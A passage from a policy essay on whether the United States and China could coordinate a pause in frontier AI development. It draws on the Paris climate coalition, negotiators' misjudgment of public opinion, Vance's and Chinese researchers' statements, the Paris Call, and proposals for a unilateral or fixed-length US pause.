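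Brazil joined the coalition late, as we would expect if governments were waiting for enough others to join. The coalition also crossed the usual divide between rich and poor countries, which made it harder for anyone to block the agreement in the name of the developing world.

Very little of the support had been hidden, however. Small island states had campaigned openly for 1.5°C for years, and more than 100 countries had backed it by the time of Copenhagen. The EU and the United States had publicly accepted a limit of 2°C. The coalition itself had been secret, and other delegations learned in Paris that these governments were prepared to act together and that large emitters would back the islands' wording. For AI, this suggests that governments whose views are already known can still surprise one another by announcing whom they will act with.

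It is hard to say how much the coalition changed the result. The United States and China had announced climate targets together a year earlier, and the agreement let each country choose its own target, so it required less of them than a treaty with fixed cuts. The coalition also included large emitters. By the Climate Change Authority's figures, the EU and the United States produced about 26% of the world's emissions in 2009, compared with 28% for China and India, which stayed out. By contrast, an alliance on AI restraint without the United States or China would include almost none of the companies that would have to slow down.

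### What negotiators believe

Officials at international talks can badly misjudge public opinion. A team at Oxford asked 191 delegates to the United Nations Environment Assembly, including politicians, UN officials and at least 24 active negotiators, what share of people worldwide would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. According to Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, their average guess was 37%, while the figure from a survey of 125 countries was 69%. People in that survey had guessed 43% for their own countries, so working on the subject professionally didn't seem to make the delegates' guesses more accurate.

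Stefania Innocenti, one of the researchers, suggested that media coverage and lobbying might explain the error, but the team said it did not yet know the cause. Her colleague Joshua Ettinger hoped the result would encourage officials "to be braver" (University of Oxford, 2025). The researchers measured only the error, not whether correcting it changes how delegates negotiate, and delegates with instructions from their governments may have little freedom to negotiate differently.

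The survey also concerned voters, whereas a pledge between governments would correct beliefs about other governments. No published study appears to have asked negotiators what they think other delegations would privately accept and compared their guesses with the truth. Such a study would be difficult because delegates would have to reveal positions their job requires them to conceal. A mediator could try it on a small scale by asking each delegation in confidence for its limit and announcing only whether the limits overlapped.

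### Where governments stand on AI restraint

In 2025, an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Soares quotes the exchange in the MIRI essay on speaking out about AI. Some of his friends thought Vance was set on a suicidal race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance took the question seriously.

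Vance's answer fits either reading, because he said what worried him about pausing alone but not what he would do if China paused. If he would want to pause too, he is in a stag hunt, and credible news that China was pausing could change his mind. The same news wouldn't change his mind if he would rather use the chance to pull further ahead. A conditional offer would have to specify how he would respond to a Chinese pause.

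An American president also has to consider voters. In June 2026, 43% of Americans said that it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, and 22% said that it was not too or not at all important, according to the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% versus 34%). Only 12% of Americans thought that the United States was ahead, while 36% thought that China was, so a president who argued that the country's lead gave it room to slow down would be relying on a lead that few voters believe in.

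Chinese officials have been more willing to endorse international rules than a slowdown. China signed a declaration on AI at a Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign, and that July it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But China called the American appeals of 2026 a Cold War tactic.

A longer Chinese argument appeared in June 2026, after Anthropic said it would back a joint pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers in Shanghai, states that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". Its practical objections are that companies can train AI out of sight in private data centres, that several generations of models would appear before a treaty was negotiated, and that thousands of smaller developers would remain outside it.

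The researchers also distrusted Anthropic itself. It had filed for its stock market listing three days before it published the proposal and released two new models five days afterwards. Its engineers were reportedly helping an American intelligence agency with offensive hacking, and its limits on military use protected mainly Americans. The proposal therefore looked like a mixture of marketing and national strategy from Shanghai, although Anthropic's rivals in California might have taken it as a sign of willingness.

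If the researchers are right about states, a pledge would reveal no hidden support in Beijing. But scholars at a Chinese state university can't easily publish the view that China should hold back, so the article is weak evidence of what they or their government think in private. Their claim is also about *voluntary* restriction. They object that companies can't bring about a pause without states to enforce it, which leaves open how they would regard an enforceable agreement between the two governments.

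The newest international statements don't settle the matter. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

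The United States and China stayed out of the Paris Call, but this revealed little about their officials' views on AI restraint, because signing would not have committed them to any. A government could stay out because it opposes all such limits, finds the proposed ones too weak, or doesn't want to join a French project. A conditional version might have been more informative. The six countries could have promised specific limits that would take effect once both Washington and Beijing had accepted them, and asked each whether it would accept if the other did.

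### Whether the United States should pause first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that Washington begin a pause before China has answered. Lifland intends the pause partly as a signal to China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably unavoidable. Amodei, who opposes a pause, instead concludes from the same rivalry that democracies must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first.

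How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing depends on how fast China moves in the meantime. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and stop for six. If Chinese labs continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to two months. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. If this halved China's speed, the lead would shrink only to five months. Even at that speed, China would catch up after a pause of 16 months, far short of the years that Lifland wants. A pause by one country can therefore give governments time to negotiate an agreement, but it can't replace one.

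An American halt would certainly be a stronger signal than a signature. An American government that secretly meant to race would have little reason to idle its best companies, but it could sign a declaration without giving anything up. Beijing might still suspect a trick, because a visible halt in California would not rule out continued work in secret. The Fudan researchers note that eight technology companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where outsiders can't see how it is used. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing a pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, with none left for training. Outside auditors could check this fairly easily, but Chinese officials would have to trust the auditors or be allowed to send their own.

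The proposal also gives China a reason to draw out negotiations. Lifland would have the US resume development if the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. A government that was determined to race would try to hide this, since every month of negotiation would bring its companies closer to the American ones. After half a year, Washington might have lost most of its lead and still not know whether China wanted an agreement. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, we should expect this outcome.

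Smaller steps would risk less. Lifland and colleagues would accept starting with rules for American companies alone and extending them to other countries later. One rule they suggest would make companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Amodei proposed a milder wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The United States could probably tolerate that delay whatever China did, but such an easy step would also do less to convince Beijing.

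A fixed-length pause would deal with some of these problems. Washington could stop for three months and promise in advance to continue for another three if and only if China stopped too and both countries admitted inspectors by a certain date. It would risk at most three months of its lead. Chinese officials would know what they had to do, and could no longer say that the Americans were only asking others to slow down. If they refused, their only objection might still be to the inspectors or to being frozen in second place, so Washington would need to ask what terms they would accept. The promise to continue would also have to survive a change of president, which is where Australia's offer failed.
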